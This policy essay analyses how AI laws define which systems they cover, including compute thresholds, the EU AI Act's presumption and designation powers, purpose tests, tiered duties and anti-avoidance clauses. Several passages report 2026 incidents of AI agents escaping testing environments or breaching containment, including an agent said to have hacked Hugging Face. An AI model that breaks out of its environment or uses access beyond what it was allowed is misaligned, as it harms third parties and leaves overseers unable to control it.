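- **Industry:** companies lobbied against the law for two years, and xAI sued.
- **The federal government:** a December 2025 executive order criticised the law by description, and the Justice Department argued in court that it forced companies to discriminate.
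- **Events elsewhere:** Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the EU's decision to delay.

Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) connects the change to scrutiny of the old law's "broad, sweeping" framework, so breadth played a part. But the Justice Department's objection would also have applied to a law that covered a single hiring tool. Even after the change, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended and the lawsuit was continuing.

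In both places, lawmakers kept most of the category and postponed or removed duties. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest a broad definition is hard to sustain politically mainly when it comes with heavy duties.

### The case for narrow definitions

People who face large penalties, such as the fines in the EU's AI Act, should be able to tell whether a law applies to them before they build anything. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations lets nearly every developer do so. Narrowing a definition helps only if the new boundary is also sharp. The EU's requirement that a system "infers" makes the category smaller but its boundary less clear, while a definition that covered all software would be clear but far too broad. Even a sharp threshold may cover many more systems over time, as the projected growth in the number of models above 10²⁶ suggests.

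A small category is also easier to supervise. If a law covers five companies, an agency can get to know each one, examine every new model and notice when a redesign seems intended to avoid a criterion, which it can't do for 50,000 companies. O'Shaughnessy accepts that excluding simple computations can make a law easier to enforce and comply with, but would start with a broad scope because people tend to overlook the harm that simple algorithms do. O'Shaughnessy would narrow the scope only where enforcement requires it or where only complex systems cause the harm.

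The best argument for a narrow definition is that it makes strict duties possible. Suppose a legislature will tolerate a total burden of €30 million a year on harmless systems. If complying costs €3,000 per system, the law can cover 10,000 harmless systems, but if it costs €300,000, the law can cover only 100. A legislature might require an outside audit before the release of a handful of the most capable models, but not before the release of every program that makes a recommendation. If a broad law imposes the same duties on every system it covers, those duties may have to be limited to forms and notices, which do little about a model that can hack into a bank. A law can avoid some of this trade-off by setting different duties for different systems.

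Strict duties also increase the incentive to avoid being covered, as the Osprey example showed. A narrow definition can therefore include a criterion that is easy to avoid if its duties are light, but not if they are strict.

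## Structures that leave fewer ways out of a rule

The capability test in SB 1047's May 2024 text and the distillation clause in New York's first RAISE Act each closed a loophole that the drafters had foreseen. Drafters can also guard against unforeseen loopholes, usually by letting an official or a court decide some cases after the developer has made its choices. This makes the rule harder to avoid, partly because developers can't as easily predict which systems it will cover.

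### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision, either of two conditions is enough to put a general-purpose model in this class:

- it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks
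- the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials must accept this conclusion unless someone shows otherwise. The Institute for Law & AI describes exceeding the threshold as sufficient but not necessary for a model to be in the class, though it is not quite sufficient because the developer can argue against the presumption.

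The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones "recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the best models improve, so older models can stop meeting it. SB 1047's backstop used a standard fixed at the 2024 level.

#### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, because developers allocate computing power before training, they should estimate the total before the main run starts and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers who expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring their use. The Commission can therefore learn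 about a model before anyone could test it, which a rule based only on capability doesn't allow.

With the notification, a developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The developer has to substantiate the argument, and if the argument fails, the model stays in the class. The European Commission (2025) expects developers to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A company might succeed if it used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations inefficiently and its model performs like the best models of two years ago. The shop that uses a giant model only to sort email would not succeed, because the argument concerns the model's capabilities rather than its use.

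A law could instead require both compute above 10²⁵ and high-impact capabilities, and make the regulator prove both. The two structures give different results when the evidence is unclear.

| Evidence about a model above 10²⁵ | Compute "and" proven capability | EU presumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It clearly has high-impact capabilities | covered | covered |
| The tests are inconclusive | outside | covered |
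| It clearly lacks them | outside | outside, if the developer proves it |

Testing a model badly doesn't help a developer avoid coverage under the presumption, or under triggers that apply when the developer can't rule an ability out. But the developer still chooses which evidence to send, so it could report only the benchmarks on which its model looks weak, a tactic Yew and colleagues foresaw.

#### Designation below the line

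The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for it to take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy
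- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria on this list, so the list is neither an "all" test nor an "any" test. No fixed number of criteria is enough, and none is essential. A developer can't calculate the cost of escaping the rule by adding up its cheapest changes, because it doesn't know which changes would be enough. It could stop at 9,999 business users, but that would only remove one presumption about one criterion. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

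The Commission's power to designate models is useful for cases like DeepSeek's V3, a strong model trained with a third of the threshold compute. The presumption didn't apply to V3, but the Commission could have considered designating it if its benchmark results and reach justified this.

The more likely designation is, the more it deters avoidance. Suppose Osprey's developer could retrain the model to fall below the line for $5 million, and complying with the duties would cost $10 million. If q is the chance that the Commission designates Osprey anyway, staying below the line costs $5 million + q × $10 million on average. That is cheaper than complying if q is below 50%.

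#### What the EU structure leaves open

Both routes into the class apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations *and* it can generate either language or, from text, images or video. This is a rule of thumb, and the Act's broader definition overrides it in exceptional cases. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets both criteria but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one kind of task. Heron, the invented biology model, isn't general-purpose either, so the Commission couldn't designate it however dangerous it was. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII matters only for models that can also do many other things.

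The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion became important in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

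The Commission's guidelines favour coverage in many such cases. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and require developers to assess systemic risk from then on. That works for a model that later goes on sale, but a company that kept its model for internal use would have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply. The guidelines also treat later work by the same developer, apparently including distillation, as part of the original model's life, which would make it harder to avoid the rules by presenting a compressed copy as a new model. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, as the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says, and a court could read the Act differently.

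#### Use of these powers by late 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The scientific panel, appointed in June, helped write later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes this work but mentions no qualified alert or designation, so the power to cover a model below the threshold seems untested.

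The power to designate models would take considerable expertise to use. Stan reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them, including claims about compute. If developers think the chance of designation is well under half, the Osprey arithmetic suggests that many will still find it worth staying below the line.

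### Rules that cover a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines what it bans by intended purpose rather than by a list of chemicals. Article II treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes, which include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

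The exemption is conjunctive, so it requires both a peaceful purpose and a quantity consistent with that purpose. Suppose a town uses two tonnes of chlorine a year to treat its water. A depot there with 400 tonnes fails the quantity condition, whatever its manager claims to intend. Inspectors can weigh the chlorine, so they don't have to rely only on the manager's stated purpose.

The treaty does have lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, from a family that wasn't on the schedules. Such chemicals therefore avoided routine inspection, but the treaty still banned their use as weapons. Its members added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019.

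The easiest way around a purpose test is to claim a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits as a purpose. The treaty's members waited until 2021 to vote that using such drugs as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement.

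A similar AI law might cover any system intended to break into networks without permission, whatever its size or design. If the law also included biological weapons, it would cover Heron if the developer intended to make one. But Osprey breaks into networks for customers who want to find their own weaknesses, and a criminal could use the same software to rob them. A purpose test works well against malicious developers who change their technology, but it does little about careless ones, whose purposes are usually lawful. The quantity condition also has no obvious equivalent for AI, because nobody can measure how much hacking ability is consistent with peaceful use.

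#### Controls on end use

Export law applies the same idea to customers. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an exporter needs a licence even for unlisted goods if the authorities tell it that the goods may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence.

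Besides the thresholds that Nvidia designed around, the US chip rules of October 2022 had an end-use control. It required a licence for many items, including less powerful chips, if the exporter knew that they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The rules defined a supercomputer by the speed of the whole machine and the space it occupied. Slowing down each chip didn't avoid this control, because a machine with enough slow chips could still meet that definition.

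In practice the control depended on what the seller knew. US export rules count both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but a seller that deals through honest-looking distributors may know very little. Nvidia told investors that the government required a licence for the H20 in 2025 because of the risk that the chip would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The end-use rule had addressed that risk for more than two years, so officials had apparently concluded that they also needed a rule on the chip itself.

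End-use controls are also hard for honest exporters, who have to investigate their customers instead of checking a table of specifications. An official notice about a particular buyer removes the uncertainty, but only where the officials have good information. AI developers can observe much of what customers do with a model if they run it on their own servers, but not if they publish the weights.

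### Duties that rise in steps

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, treats the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence as the main danger. He proposes duties that increase with the number of these properties a system has.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | no duties | no duties |
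| One | no duties | depends on the risk and use |
| Two | registration | approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | approval of a safety and security plan | stricter safety case, including control and shutdown |

Aguirre would prohibit systems that exceed a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model, until states agreed internationally to lift the cap.

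The effect on avoidance depends on how much the cost of the duties rises with each additional criterion a system meets. Suppose the duties cost $1 million for a system that meets one of Osprey's three criteria, $4 million for two and $10 million for all three.

| Osprey's design | Redesign | Duties | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Add an approver | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
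| Add an approver and retrain | $7 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| Make all three changes | $27 million | $0 | $27 million |

The developer adds the approver, as it did under the "all" test. Graduated duties have moved the incentive to the boundary between two tiers, but Osprey still has $4 million of duties instead of escaping the law altogether.

A legislature could remove the incentive by making the top step smaller. If the duties cost $3.5 million for meeting one criterion, $8.5 million for two and $10 million for three, every redesign would cost Osprey's developer more than leaving the system unchanged. But the steps add up to the top tier's total cost, so a smaller step at the top means larger ones below it. A harmless program that meets one criterion would bear $3.5 million of duties instead of $1 million, and the developer of a system that meets two criteria would save $5 million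 in duties by no longer meeting one of them.

Aguirre's proposal is meant to steer developers towards AI tools that lack at least one of the three properties, and it applies stricter liability to systems that have all three. If a developer really removes a system's autonomy, the rule has worked, just as if Osprey had lost its ability to break into networks.

However, autonomy is easy to restore. A general and intelligent model that only answers questions can become an agent once somebody connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. Its developer would have the second tier's duties, even though customers could easily turn the model into a third-tier system. The law could address this by applying the wording "could be easily modified to exhibit", from President Biden's order, to autonomy, but that would also put many ordinary chatbots in the top tier. All three properties are also matters of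 degree, so officials would need to set three thresholds before any developer could be sure of its tier.

Tiers also have a political advantage. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on advice to California's governor, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) observe that debates often stall over whether one threshold is too burdensome for one kind of company. They suggest using several definitions in the same law, so that a smaller company might have to report on its models but not run the same evaluations as a large one.

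### Rules that cover the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer, which avoids the question of which models to cover. They suggest a trigger such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that met the trigger would have duties for its whole frontier programme, including unreleased models it uses internally.

The company then can't escape its duties by distilling a model, training it with fewer operations or having it reason for longer. The question about agents that escape a laboratory before release also becomes easier, because the duties don't depend on putting a model on the market. As with any numerical threshold, a company just above the line can get out by cutting its spending slightly, but one that spends $10 billion a year would have to give up most of the activity that the law is meant to regulate.

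The four invented models from the section on compute thresholds show the weakness. The flagship's developer spends about $10 billion a year on AI, well above the trigger. The developer of the cheap run spent $3 billion over three years, an average of $1 billion a year, which is right at the trigger. The maker of the distilled model spends about $400 million a year and the start-up about $500 million, so both are below it. Yet the distilled model can do nearly everything the flagship can, and the start-up's model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

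Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, because they argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models and not from their creators, "who vary considerably". The case for the proposed trigger is strongest while frontier development costs billions of dollars, and weakens as smaller companies catch up. The argument that new dangers appear first at the frontier, which gives others time to prepare, supports both this trigger and compute thresholds, and has the same limits for both.

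A spending trigger also covers some companies that the rule isn't aimed at. A carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software would have the duties of a frontier developer. A rule that also required the company to have trained a large general-purpose model, as the FRONTIER Act does, would exclude the carmaker. Joining the two tests with "or" would cover both the carmaker and a start-up that has trained such a model but spends too little to meet the spending test.

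A company could also try to escape the rule by splitting up. Two firms that each spend $900 million would both be below the trigger, so a law needs to add up the spending of companies under common control. Splitting into truly independent firms would put a frontier developer at a disadvantage, because those firms would lose the benefit of sharing staff, chips and results. Companies would know in advance whether the rule covered them, since the relevant figures are in their own accounts.

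### Clauses against avoidance

Tax lawyers have long dealt with people who arrange their affairs around a definition. Tax treaties often reduce the tax that one country charges on payments to residents of another, so a company from a third country may route a payment through a treaty country to get the lower rate. Many treaties gained a principal purpose test through a multilateral convention in force since 2018. The test denies the benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was *one of* the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions.

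In one example from the official commentary on the OECD's model treaty, a company whose country has no tax treaty assigns its right to dividends to a bank in a country that has one, mainly to reduce the tax, and loses the treaty benefit. In another, a manufacturer compares three similar countries as sites for a new factory and chooses the one with a treaty. It keeps the benefit because it is expanding its business and tax treaties exist to encourage such investment.

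An AI law could keep a system covered after a change if one of the change's principal purposes was to avoid the law, unless the change reduces the danger that the law addresses. Osprey's developer could then no longer avoid coverage by adding an approver who approves everything. It could still avoid coverage by removing Osprey's ability to break into networks, even if its only motive was to avoid the law. This clause would distinguish cosmetic changes from real improvements, which counting criteria can't do.

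The clause can also make avoidance more expensive than designation does, because the regulator can add a fine. Suppose the developer again retrains Osprey for $5 million, and the regulator applies the clause with probability q, imposing the $10 million of duties plus an $8 million fine. Avoidance then costs $5 million + q × $18 million on average, which exceeds the $10 million cost of the duties alone if q is above about 28%, compared with 50% without the fine.

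The test works less well when there is no earlier version to compare. A developer that plans a new model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations hasn't changed anything. It may have chosen that size to stay below 10²⁶, or because it couldn't afford more chips, and the model is the same in either case. Internal emails might reveal the motive, but companies would soon learn not to mention it in them. Honest developers near the threshold would have to keep records of why they chose a size, and some would comply with the rule just in case it covered them.

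A narrower clause creates less uncertainty. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law separately makes it a crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report. That law clearly forbids depositing $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday for that reason. An AI law could likewise forbid dividing one training run between companies to keep each below a threshold. But such a clause covers only the methods its drafters describe, so it is closer to New York's distillation clause than to the principal purpose test.

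### Powers to change the threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can raise or lower them without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. Under the US FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the official could only raise the thresholds.

So far the Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note from February 2026 in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority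 for the year but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵.

Raising the threshold would ease the burden on developers of unremarkable models, but it would make the law depend more on designation. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶ operations, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would no longer fall under the presumption, and the Commission would have to notice it and make the case for designating it. The powers to raise the threshold and to designate models therefore need to develop together, so it is unfortunate that the internal note gave them different priorities.

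American agencies face more legal obstacles. The Institute for Law & AI explains that an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and reply to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of important rules usually adds several months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, and the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for part of its October 2023 chip rules.

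Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They had to defer to any reasonable reading until the Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright* (2024). In 2011, for example, a court found a statute ambiguous and upheld the Energy Department's 2010 definition of "small electric motor", which included motors of up to 3 horsepower, although manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A similar definition would be easier to challenge now, because Congress hadn't expressly authorised the department to define the term. Congress can avoid this problem by expressly authorising an agency to define a term. But if it authorises the agency only to change the compute threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute stops being a good one.

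Arnold and Bernardo raise three concerns about giving agencies wider powers to update the law. Updates may surprise companies, and agencies may extend the law far beyond its original aim or lack the knowledge to update it well. Their remedies include regular reviews and a clause that limits what an update may cover. Such a clause might restrict updates to the most advanced models in at least one field and to those that substantially increase a named risk. The agency could then lower a compute threshold to reach a new hacking model, but couldn't use the same power to regulate every chatbot.

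A definition can also adjust without an official changing any number. The Institute for Law & AI discusses tests of whether a model is unfamiliar, by analogy with a US law that requires permission to manufacture chemicals that aren't on an official list of known ones. The definition would stop covering models once regulators understood them. This would suit a law about unknown dangers, and would spare developers who repeat what others have done. It would work much less well for biological weapons, because a model that is widely known to help with them is still dangerous. Developers would also have a reason to present each model as a small variation on an old one, and the regulator would have to decide how much novelty is enough.

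Updating a rule doesn't prevent avoidance, but it limits how long each method works. A regulator can stop further sales of a redesigned chip, as the US did with the A800 and H800, but it can do much less about a model whose weights were published while the model was still below the threshold.

The ratings in the table are judgements about typical versions of each structure. A law can combine several structures, as the EU's does with presumption, designation and updating.

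| Structure | Cost of escape | False alarms | Predictability | Dependence on a capable regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presumption with rebuttal and designation | high only if designation is likely | few, if developers can afford to rebut | good above the line, poor below it | very high |
| Purpose-based catch-all | high for redesigns, low for a plausible cover story | few | poor for products with both good and bad uses | high, especially for information about users |
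| Graduated duties | low for each step, high for leaving altogether | many, mostly with light duties | moderate | moderate |
| Company-based trigger | very high for the largest developers, low near the line | some large firms with harmless AI | good | low for deciding who is covered |
| General anti-avoidance clause | higher for cosmetic changes, if detection is likely | few | poor near the line | high |
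| Power to change the threshold | rises when officials close an escape | fewer, if officials also remove outdated coverage | good between changes | high |
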